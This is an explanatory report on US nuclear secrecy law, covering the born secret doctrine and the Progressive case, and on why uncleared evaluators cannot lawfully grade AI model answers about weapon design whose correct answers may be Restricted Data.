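# Grading AI outputs when the correct answers are Restricted Data under US nuclear secrecy law

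## What US nuclear secrecy law covers and who may see it

Restricted Data is the US legal category for information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material that explodes in them, and the use of that material for energy. Congress created the category in 1946. Information in it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and only people the government has cleared may see it. The law now complicates testing whether a language model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Developers and outside evaluators usually test this by asking the model questions and grading its answers, but the correct answers to many weapons questions are Restricted Data.

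Suppose three people at an AI company ask a new model about weapon design, and it returns a page of fluent explanation with figures. Two of them are engineers without clearances. They have no lawful access to a reference for checking the answer, so they can judge little more than whether it reads well. The third is a physicist who also works for a nuclear weapons laboratory and holds a clearance. She may see at once whether the figures are right, but if she tells her colleagues, she may be passing Restricted Data to people who aren't authorized to receive it.

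To grade a model, an evaluator usually writes a set of questions and an answer key, which gives a reference answer or scoring guide for each question. If a question asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in degrees Celsius, the key might read "100, accept 99 to 101". A grader, either a human expert or a program, compares the model's answers with the key and marks each one right, wrong or partly right. The program may be anything from a simple text comparison to a second language model that receives the answer, the key and marking instructions. The evaluator then adds up the marks to get a score. Writing the key and applying it both require access to the correct answers, so when those answers are Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act covers both jobs.

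### The statutory definition

Physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission before any government asked them to. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the practice to Leo Szilard's efforts from February 1939 and to a committee that began reviewing fission papers before publication in June 1940. The Army's wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, then imposed far stricter controls, and after the war Congress had to decide which of them to keep. The first draft of the peacetime law, which Senator McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The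 Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore controlled nearly all nuclear information, which it named Restricted Data.

Congress replaced that statute with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which remains in force with amendments. The definition, as the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets it out, opens with the words "all data" and has three branches:

- how atomic weapons are designed, made or used;
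- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified, or has moved to another category, under section 142 of the Act.

*The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, defines two of the terms. An "atomic weapon" is any device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The missile or aircraft that carries the device is not included if it is a separable part. "Design" covers specifications, plans, drawings and blueprints, the research and development data pertinent to them, and the information they contain, so a figure copied from a blueprint is also "design". For weapons, the 1946 definition of Restricted Data named only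 manufacture and utilization; the 1954 Act added "design".

### Why the information is born secret

The born secret doctrine follows from the words "all data" and the single exception to them. Every fact on the listed subjects is Restricted Data unless the government has released it or moved it out of the category. The government cannot have done either with a fact nobody knew, so a new fact about weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as someone works it out, without a stamp or an official's decision. Quist, who uses the older phrase "born classified", writes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, only to remove it from the category. The reason he gives for the rule is that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it needs control immediately, before any official has reviewed it.

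Most US government secrets, unlike Restricted Data, become classified only when an official with the proper authority determines that they need protection. These secrets are called National Security Information, and presidents have set the rules for them by executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. The order covers only government information, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* defines as information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. If an engineer with no government connection designs a better radar, officials cannot classify her design under the order. If she worked out part of a nuclear weapon design instead, the Atomic Energy Act would, on a plain reading, make her notes Restricted Data as she wrote them.

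The Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the weapons-secrecy functions of the Atomic Energy Commission, applies the doctrine with more room for judgement than Quist's account suggests. Under DOE's rules, in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is protected from its creation, but it is only presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". To keep it classified, the director must also find that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The director may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. It is less clear whether this procedure fits the statute and how it applies to information with a private author.

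### Neighbouring categories

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite the name. It is information that DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly removed from the Restricted Data category because it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and they judge that the safeguards for ordinary defence information will protect it adequately. Congress kept one extra restriction in section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets officials share the information with another country or a regional defence organization only under a formal agreement for cooperation. Another category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, covers information on other countries' nuclear programmes that DOE and the Director of National Intelligence have removed from the Restricted Data category for intelligence purposes. Since 2013 the Act has let DOE and the Department of Defense return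 weapon design information to the Restricted Data category, and let DOE and the Director of National Intelligence do the same with foreign programme information.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is a category below the classified ones. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* directs the Secretary of Energy to issue regulations or orders against the unauthorized dissemination of certain unclassified information on atomic energy defence programmes, including the design of production facilities. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* describes the category as covering certain unclassified government information. For an evaluator, this means that unclassified material may still not be free to publish, at least if it comes from the government.

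### Clearances and need-to-know

Before anyone may see Restricted Data, the Act requires an investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that access will not endanger the common defence and security. Contractors and licensees must agree in writing to keep the data from anyone who has not been through both steps. DOE may rely on another agency's investigation if that agency has cleared the person, and it may make exceptions that it finds clearly consistent with the national interest. Defence Department staff, contractors and members of the armed forces can instead get access if the head of the relevant defence agency certifies that their duties require the data and that access is safe.

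DOE grants two clearances, Q and L. People with a Q clearance can see Restricted Data at every level, up to Top Secret. People with an L clearance can see Restricted Data only at Confidential, its lowest level, although they can also see Formerly Restricted Data and National Security Information up to Secret. Under Part 1045, information is Top Secret if its release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security and Secret if it could cause "serious damage", while the test for Confidential is undue risk. An evaluation team with L clearances could therefore work on some nuclear questions but could not open an answer key classified as Secret Restricted Data.

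Besides holding the right clearance, a person must need the particular information for a particular job, a condition known as need-to-know. Quist attributes the idea in this field to civilians on the National Defense Research Committee, a body of scientists and administrators that President Roosevelt set up in June 1940. The committee limited each worker to the classified information that his own task required, partly to convince sceptical officers that academics could keep secrets. General Groves then enforced the rule throughout the Manhattan Project, where it caused a significant delay at least once. The physicist in the example above may have a clearance that covers the subject of the model's answer, but no reason in her laboratory job to consult the documents that would show whether the answer is correct.

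### How information leaves the category, and who decides

Section 142 of the Act provides for declassifying Restricted Data. The U.S. Code version directs the Atomic Energy Commission (now DOE) to determine from time to time which Restricted Data "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to declassify them. If the data relate primarily to the military use of weapons, DOE and the Department of Defense decide together, and the President decides if they disagree. Under the policy in the neighbouring section, officials must control Restricted Data so as to assure the common defence, but must also permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information on atomic energy.

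Under Part 1045, officials deciding whether to classify information ask whether knowledgeable observers already know it so widely that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. They also consider whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon or help anyone defeat an American one, and how publication would affect foreign relations, public debate, economic growth and the cost of government programmes. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data, even for retired weapons, while basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors and generic weapons effects are presumed unclassified. Classification can also vary within a subject. For example, the rules generally treat the physical and chemical properties of plutonium at standard temperature and pressure as unclassified, but generally treat the properties of materials under the conditions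 of a nuclear explosion as Restricted Data if they are useful mainly for designing weapons.

DOE must review its classification guides at least every five years, and any member of the public may propose that it declassify something. No date or event automatically declassifies Restricted Data, and neither does a leak. If a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, DOE will consider declassifying the information, but the published version remains as classified as the original until DOE does so.

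The rules separate decisions about information from decisions about documents, and give them to different people.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is this new information Restricted Data? | Director of DOE's Office of Classification |
| Is this information Restricted Data, if private persons produced it without a government contract? | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, in writing |
| Does this internal document contain Restricted Data? | An RD Derivative Classifier |
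| May a document that might contain Restricted Data go to the public? | Director of the Office of Classification, or a DOE official with delegated authority |
| Can this Restricted Data be declassified? | Director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, jointly with the Department of Defense for data on the military utilization of weapons |

The official a grading project would deal with most often is an RD Derivative Classifier. This person has special training and technical expertise in one area, and decides whether content is classified by checking it against an approved classification guide or a marked source document, without making a new assessment of the danger. A contractor's employee can hold the role if an agency designates them in writing. An AI company with no such arrangement has no one on staff who can determine whether a transcript is classified.

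If no guide covers the content, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance classifies it. If a new determination is needed, the director has 90 days from receipt to report the result. Those limits suit a disputed paragraph in a report, but a model can produce thousands of novel paragraphs in an afternoon, and the guides were not written with that volume in mind.

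The rules in Part 1045 could lapse, though not soon. On 29 May 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have given Part 1045 a conditional expiry date, extendable by the Secretary, five years after the rule took effect. DOE withdrew it on 9 July after receiving adverse comments. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an identical proposed rule was then still pending. In August, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained Part 1045's allocation of authority. Expiry would remove the procedures for applying the statutory definition but leave the definition itself in force.

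### Offences and injunctions

The Act punishes both passing on Restricted Data and acquiring it, and the penalties depend heavily on the person's state of mind. The main provisions of the U.S. Code are these:

| Section of Title 42 | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment, or a term of years, a $100,000 fine, or both |
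| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used for such injury or advantage | Ten years' imprisonment, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment, or a term of years, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2277 | Disclosure by present or former federal employees, service members, contractors or licensees to an unauthorized person | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

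Sections 2274 and 2275 also cover attempts and conspiracies, and section 2274 applies whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under either section. They also needed the Attorney General's express direction until Congress removed that requirement in 1990, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

On this wording, an evaluator who asks a model a weapons question for safety reasons and receives a correct answer has not committed the offence of acquiring Restricted Data, because that offence requires a hostile purpose. Passing the answer on is riskier, because section 2274(b) requires only reason to believe that the data will be used to harm the United States or help another country. Someone who posts an accurate design detail on a public website would have trouble denying that they had reason to believe this.

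The cleared physicist faces a different provision, section 2277 in the U.S. Code, which requires no intent to harm anyone. If she knowingly confirms a secret figure to her two colleagues, her good motives are no defence on the face of the text. The fine is small, but she would presumably lose her clearance and with it her laboratory job. The section also covers "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" the data, without repeating the limit to people with government ties. An uncleared colleague who arranged for her to mark the answers might arguably be covered.

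Under section 2280, if DOE judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction. The court may grant a temporary or permanent one if DOE shows that the person has violated the Act or is about to. The section does not require intent, so it also applies to a publisher who means no harm. The government used this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeals court could rule on the scope of the born secret doctrine.

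## Deciding whether an AI output can be Restricted Data

An evaluator with a transcript about weapon design must determine whether the Atomic Energy Act covers it before letting anyone else read or grade it. That depends on the subject of the text and on whether the government has declassified the information. It may also matter that a machine wrote the text, and who passed it to whom. Lawyers have little guidance on those last two points beyond a 1979 court case that ended without a final ruling.

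### Subject, declassification and authorship

The subject is usually easiest to judge, but some subjects become secret only when the work succeeds. Quist describes DOE procedures that let researchers work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. He describes such information as classified at "adolescence" instead of at birth.

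A leak doesn't declassify anything, so an evaluator who finds the model's answer on a website learns where the model might have gotten it, but not whether DOE has declassified it.

The words "all data" make no exception for private authors, and the government relied on this in 1979. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) quotes a brief in which government lawyers argued that a journalist's original work could be Restricted Data. They wrote that Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from getting out before the United States could assess it. This was only one side's argument, but the reasoning doesn't depend on a human author, and it applies at least as well to a program that writes faster than officials can read.

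### *United States v. Progressive*

The journalist was Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, asked him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. He had no clearance and no access to classified documents, although someone may have let classified information slip in conversation. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading, interviewing DOE officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and studying the Congressional Record. From this he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works.

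The magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers, and one copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He urged the editors not to print the article and, when they refused, sent it to DOE. The editors then submitted their final version themselves, with a covering letter that asked DOE to verify its technical accuracy, according to the judge who heard the case (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Two senior officials reviewed the article and concluded that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data. DOE asked the magazine not to publish it and offered to help rewrite the classified passages. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March 1979.

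The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that the article also contained a core of unpublished information. It also stressed its claim that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the material. Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, objected in his column that every invention combines facts in the public domain. He argued that the government's theory would immediately make any invention in the atomic field government property.

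Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation develop one faster by steering it away from dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

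The defendants soon asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government weapons reports, which then sat on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, for several years according to the defendants. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. In a second opinion in June 1979, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren refused. He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine articles were too vague and speculative to count as disclosure. On that reasoning, an answer that a model learned from a leaked document would still be Restricted Data.

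The case collapsed in September. Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had written a letter to a senator that included his own hydrogen bomb design. DOE declared the letter classified and obtained a court order against a student newspaper in California, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it anyway. The government then moved to drop both cases. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dated 1 October, contains only the case details and the word "dismissed". *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

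### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the government stepped in, uncleared experts could not tell whether Morland was right. DeVolpi and colleagues, four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, reviewed his draft in February 1979 without access to hydrogen bomb secrets. They found serious technical errors and thought the general layout reasonable, but they couldn't tell how closely his diagrams matched real warheads or what he had left out.

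The government's own evidence largely answered them. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that sizeable portions of the text described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and Warren quoted him in a published opinion. Another affidavit, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, linked some of Morland's lines to the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bomb tests. In June, Warren called the article "accurate, detailed and comprehensive" and named the three concepts.

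A group of Argonne scientists had complained about this in an April letter to Senator John Glenn. They wrote that the government was tacitly acknowledging that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. DOE classified their letter too. Hansen had already run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, which the first entrant whose design DOE classified would win. DOE's classification decisions would in effect grade the entries.

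### What the ruling settles

The ruling is weak precedent. Warren needed to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, along with irreparable harm and a favourable balance of interests, to grant a preliminary injunction. He relied on written statements, without hearing experts cross-examined, and concluded that publication "would likely" violate the Act. A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and no court has ruled directly on the born secret doctrine since.

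Still, the ruling shows how a judge might read the statute. Warren applied it to a private author without a clearance, held that "communicates" includes publishing in a magazine, and found the relevant provisions neither vague nor overbroad.

Warren did not have to decide whether a text made up entirely of published facts can be Restricted Data. By his account in June, the public literature might have contained two of the three concepts when he issued the injunction, but not the third. On that account, Morland's article disclosed something new even if a combination of public facts does not count as new. Warren did stress the skill needed to pick out relevant facts and make the right guesses, so he might have accepted the government's theory about combinations. But an AI output that assembles only published facts would raise the question he did not have to decide.

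The government's practice has been clearer than the case law. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. The lab arranged Q clearances for them because anything they worked out would be born secret.

### The Phillips paper

Writers often cite a second case. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on designing a crude atomic bomb from public information. According to Time, the paper "had to be classified by the Federal Government". *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, also says that the government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute.

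The better evidence suggests that officials did not classify Phillips's paper. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no classified information, awarded the paper an A and took it out of circulation himself. The government never seized it. *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange's account in Princeton's alumni magazine, mentions no government action against the paper. Lange reports that Phillips and Dyson gladly went to the press, and that Phillips turned down a Pakistani request for a copy. Goodale wrote in March 1979 that, on its own theory, the government "could have enjoined" publication of the paper, which would be an odd way to put it if officials had already classified the work. Goodale gets the date wrong and calls the paper a senior thesis, so his account isn't fully reliable.

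Under the born secret doctrine, though, parts of the paper could be Restricted Data even if no official has said so. The episode shows that the government can leave such a document alone, but an evaluator can infer little from it about the document's legal status.

### Model outputs and model weights

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may well apply to AI. They read *Progressive* as showing that the born secret doctrine extends to combinations of public facts, so a model that produces bomb instructions could be communicating Restricted Data. They see "a high chance" of liability even if the model drew only on public sources. The first part of the argument is sound, but the estimate of liability is too confident. It assumes an answer to the question about combinations that Warren left open, and liability also depends on someone's state of mind.

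The offence in section 2274 also requires a person who does the communicating, since it applies to "whoever" has Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to another person. Software can't be charged with a crime. If a company hosts the model, its servers send the answer to the user, so the company is the obvious candidate for the communicator, even though nobody there chose or read the words. If an evaluator runs a downloaded model on her own computer, nobody communicates the answer until she shows it to a colleague, and then she is the communicator.

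Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that the model itself might be born secret. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it writes. Zhang and Henderson argue that if the weights contain nuclear secrets that the public can extract, then the weights, or at least the relevant part of them, may be Restricted Data from the moment training puts the information there. If a company keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs are Restricted Data. The statute offers some support, since section 2274 covers any item "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and an item could arguably incorporate a secret that nobody can read directly from it.

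The distinction between open and closed models is harder to defend. Locking a classified document in a safe doesn't declassify it, and putting a filter on a model shouldn't change the status of its weights. Openness matters more to whether someone has communicated the data, because posting weights online makes them available to anyone. If weights can be Restricted Data, closed weights can be too, and a company's uncleared engineers could possess Restricted Data just by doing their jobs.

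A model may also work out an answer it never stored. One of the physicists advising *The Progressive* swore that any competent physicist could derive Morland's content from an encyclopaedia article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dismissed the public articles the defendants cited, including that one, as speculation. It did not argue that a source becomes Restricted Data because a clever reader could derive a secret from it. By the same logic, weights that hold general physics and an ability to reason would not be Restricted Data, even if some of the model's outputs were. It is hard to tell whether a given model fits this description, because an evaluator who sees only the answer may not know whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

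Zhang and Henderson want the government to issue guidance on these questions. Part 1045's existing procedure for privately produced information doesn't specify whether a set of model weights counts as information about a weapon.

### Reason to believe

Even if an output is Restricted Data, a conviction under section 2274(b) depends on the "reason to believe" test, which Zhang and Henderson think may be easy to meet. They read Warren as having more or less taken the magazine's belief for granted once he found the information harmful. They add that AI developers have themselves warned of such dangers, citing an October 2024 statement by Anthropic that real risks from frontier models, including nuclear ones, had come substantially closer.

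Warren's opinion gives them some support. The statute requires the defendant to have reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury, but Warren asked whether publication "would injure" the country, which is easier to show. On the other hand, DOE's general counsel told the editors on 1 March 1979 that their article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would harm the United States, and another official repeated the warning in person the next day. By the time the editors decided to publish, they had good reason to believe that doing so would cause harm.

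An AI developer that has warned about future models in general is in a different position, because it has not learned that a particular answer is correct. An uncleared evaluator usually can't find out. If DOE told either of them that a specific transcript contained Restricted Data, passing it on afterwards would look much more like what the magazine planned to do. A criminal case would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Warren was judging only what was likely.

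Prosecutors may also avoid bringing charges because a trial can reveal or confirm the secret they want to protect. Even when Restricted Data is involved, they often use the espionage laws instead of the Atomic Energy Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent, had shared nuclear weapons data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage. An evaluator who accidentally gets a secret from a model and reports it to DOE seems unlikely to be prosecuted.

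### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about a secret, but it doesn't decide whether the secret is Restricted Data. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a Vietnam War study that was still classified. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Warren said Morland's article met that test, but he found only that it "could" help a medium-sized nation move faster. An appeals court might well have found that too weak. The government would often have a harder case against a single page of a model's output than against Morland's full account.

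Goodale also argued that "communicate" in the Atomic Energy Act does not mean "publish", because judges in the Pentagon Papers case had drawn that distinction in the similar wording of the Espionage Act. Warren disagreed. If Goodale was right, his argument would help someone who publicly posts a transcript or a set of weights, but it would do little for a company whose model answers one user in private, since that is communication on almost any reading.

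A model's output may not be protected speech, because a program may have no message it means to convey. But the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda on the basis of readers' right to receive it, and an evaluator's own report is human speech. The Court has also accepted serious limits on speech for national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on aiding designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution. An evaluator might have a good constitutional defence, but it would rest on an argument that no higher court has accepted in a nuclear secrecy case.

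### Whether a wrong answer can be Restricted Data

The definition of Restricted Data doesn't clearly exclude wrong answers, which models often give confidently. It covers "all data concerning" weapon design and does not mention accuracy, so read literally, it would include a weapon dimension that a model made up.

Mistakes don't make a whole document unclassified. A transcript with nine wrong figures and one correct secret still contains the secret. DOE found Secret Restricted Data in Morland's article even though it contained errors, which he corrected in print a month after it came out. DOE also classified Hansen's letter, although his design was not as good as Morland's.

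A design that doesn't work can also be secret. American scientists spent years on an early hydrogen bomb concept before calculations in 1950 showed that it would fail. If a model described a classified failure of this kind, its output would be bad advice on how to build a weapon but an accurate report of secret research. Another country could use the information to avoid the same failure.

Pure invention is different because a made-up number generally gives an adversary no useful information. DOE could therefore hardly find the undue risk it needs to keep the number classified. The rule on new isotope separation methods supports the same conclusion, since it applies only once there is a sign that the method might work. In *Progressive*, both the government and Warren distinguished Morland's accurate account from public speculation, but they were discussing whether the secret was already out,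 not whether speculation can itself be Restricted Data. Pure invention probably falls outside the category in practice, but no court has said so.

That is little help to an evaluator who can't tell an invented answer from a true one. If the boiling point of water were secret, an answer of 60°C would reveal nothing by itself, while an answer of 100°C would reveal the secret. An uncleared evaluator would have no lawful reference for telling them apart, so she would have to handle both with the same care.

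| Model output | Can it be Restricted Data? | How firmly the law answers |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook fact that the government has declassified | No | Firmly. The definition excludes declassified data, but a fact's appearance in a textbook doesn't prove that the government released it |
| New combination of published facts about weapon design | Probably, in the government's view | Weakly. The government argued for this in *Progressive*, but Warren also found information that was not public |
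| Correct new derivation of a weapon design detail | Yes, on a plain reading | Fairly firmly on the text and on government practice, but no appeals court has tested whether the doctrine is constitutional |
| Plausible error about weapon design | Possibly, if it contains correct secrets or describes a real classified failure; probably not if it is pure invention | Hardly at all. The definition does not mention accuracy, and no court has decided the point |

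## Why an uncleared grader cannot confirm a correct answer

Evaluators usually write an answer key, train the graders, mark the answers, measure how often the graders agree, and study the errors. An uncleared team can carry out most of these steps with weapons questions, but without the correct answers its marks are little evidence of whether the model was right. A cleared expert may know the answers, but she would disclose the secret by telling the team which of the model's answers are right.

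### Ordinary grading, step by step

In unclassified nuclear science, grading works normally. *Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 100 questions written by specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a DOE lab. An expert marked each answer as correct (5), partly correct (4), wrong but related to the question (3), unrelated but still about nuclear science (2), or irrelevant or nonsensical (1). The researchers decided against automatic text matching because it would give half marks to "H" as the symbol for helium (He), although H is hydrogen. A number can also be close but wrong, such as 7.99 for oxygen's atomic number of 8, because an atom can't have a fractional number of protons.

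An uncleared author can write a question about weapon design, but she has to take the answer from public sources, which may be wrong or incomplete, and she has no way to check it. A wrong answer will penalize models that answer correctly, and a right one may be Restricted Data. Marked answers could also be classified even without the key, if a reader could work out the secret from the marks, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction* defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information.

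Evaluators typically train graders on sample answers that an expert has already marked, then discuss with them where their marks differed from the expert's. Each sample marked "correct" reveals part of the answer key. The marking instructions can reveal it too, since anyone who reads "accept 99 to 101" can guess that the reference answer is 100.

An uncleared grader can still use the bottom of a scale like the one at Pacific Northwest, because she can recognize nonsense and answers unrelated to the question. But she can't reliably tell whether an answer on the right topic is correct, and this can reverse the ranking of two models. In the results Acharya and colleagues report for four small models of the time, Llama 2 gave 27 correct answers and Flan-T5 gave 13. A grader who could only count answers that were at least related to the question would put Flan-T5 ahead, 76 to 58.

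A language model used in place of the human grader also needs the answer key to grade weapons answers, though current models could easily handle the helium question. Without the key, the model relies on what it learned in training, which the uncleared team can't check either. Its written explanations may also contain Restricted Data.

Without an answer key, the team can measure only how often two graders give the same answer the same mark. High agreement usually suggests that the marking instructions are clear, but it doesn't show that the marks are right. Two graders who learned that water boils at 100°C would both mark that answer correct for La Paz, Bolivia, where water boils at about 88°C because of the altitude. Uncleared weapons experts have read much the same public literature, so they are likely to share its mistakes.

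Finally, evaluators study the wrong answers to learn why the model failed. The model may have lacked a fact, made an arithmetic error or misread the question, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. An uncleared team can catch arithmetic errors, but it can't tell which answers are wrong because the model lacked a secret fact. A cleared team can, but its notes would be even more sensitive than its marks, because explaining what is wrong with an answer often means giving the right one.

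### Why statistics cannot repair the marks

An evaluator might accept that an uncleared expert makes mistakes and try to correct for them afterwards. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are really right. The expert passes right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, so the share that she passes overall is

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

Rearranging gives the true accuracy:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

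The evaluator can observe only *q*. If the expert passes half the answers, the true accuracy depends entirely on how good a judge she is:

| Rate of passing right answers (*a*) | Rate of passing wrong answers (*b*) | True accuracy when half the answers pass (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

The same marks could come from a model that is right a third of the time or one that is right two thirds of the time. With no limits on *a* and *b*, they could come from a model with any accuracy from zero to 100 per cent. Marking ten thousand answers instead of a hundred would make *q* more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

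To measure *a* and *b* directly, someone has to check the expert's marks on a sample of answers against the key. The evaluator could measure them on unclassified questions instead, but the expert can remember or look up the answers to those, so she will probably judge better on them than on secret questions. Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without a key by comparing three or more graders, but the usual methods assume that graders make mistakes independently, which is unlikely for people who learned the subject from the same books.

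An uncleared expert's grades can also make one model look more accurate than another when it only writes better. Suppose two models each answer 30 per cent of questions correctly, and the expert passes 80 per cent of the correct answers from either. She passes only 20 per cent of the older model's wrong answers because they are clumsily written, but half of the newer model's because they are written well. Her overall pass rate is then 38 per cent for the older model and 59 per cent for the newer one, although the two are equally accurate.

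### Why a cleared expert cannot simply say

The physicist with a weapons laboratory clearance could settle many of these doubts, but federal rules forbid it for anything already in public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy or classification status of Restricted Data in the open literature. The rule also covers information they only suspect is Restricted Data.

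The Department of Energy (DOE) gives its employees and contractors detailed guidance on its "no comment" policy in *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), which appears to be the latest version, although the regulation it cites has since been renumbered. DOE counts any activity as a comment if it would let an uncleared person locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Reading a secret in a public article is normally not a comment, and neither is saving the article if it has no classification markings. But employees must not write "correct" beside the secret. If they do, a classifier has to review the annotated copy, which then needs the same protection as the secret itself.

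Under the same guidance, employees may collect public articles on a subject such as uranium centrifuges but must not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information. By the same reasoning, a physicist who looked through a model's public answers and saved only the correct ones would be grading them.

DOE defines open literature as publicly available material, so a transcript from a private test of an unreleased model probably doesn't qualify. The physicist still isn't free to mark it, because section 2277 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code bans knowing disclosure, and that ban probably covers confirming a figure the engineers already have.

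If the physicist rejects wrong answers but goes quiet at the right ones, her silence confirms the right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer may be safe on its own, since an invented figure is probably not Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy (DOE) lets employees comment in unclassified discussions when they know that the specific information is unclassified. But DOE warns employees that selective use of "no comment" may confirm classified information. It suggests that they give a stock reply to any question about a classified subject: "We do not comment on this type of information."

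### When the classification marking becomes the grade

An official who reviews transcripts can reveal the correct answer by choosing which ones to classify. Suppose again that the boiling point of water were secret, and that a model, asked ten times, answered 100°C three times and gave seven other values once each. If the official classified the three matching answers and released the other seven, anyone who had seen the full list would know the boiling point. Chuck Hansen's hydrogen bomb contest in the 1970s relied on the same effect.

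DOE's restrictions on classification reviews only partly prevent this. When a document is in the open literature, employees may not tell uncleared people the result of a review, or even that one is under way, but they may tell the person who submitted the document. That exception makes sense for an author checking whether an article is safe to publish. If officials followed the same practice with AI transcripts, they could tell the result to an evaluator who had submitted the transcripts to get a grade.

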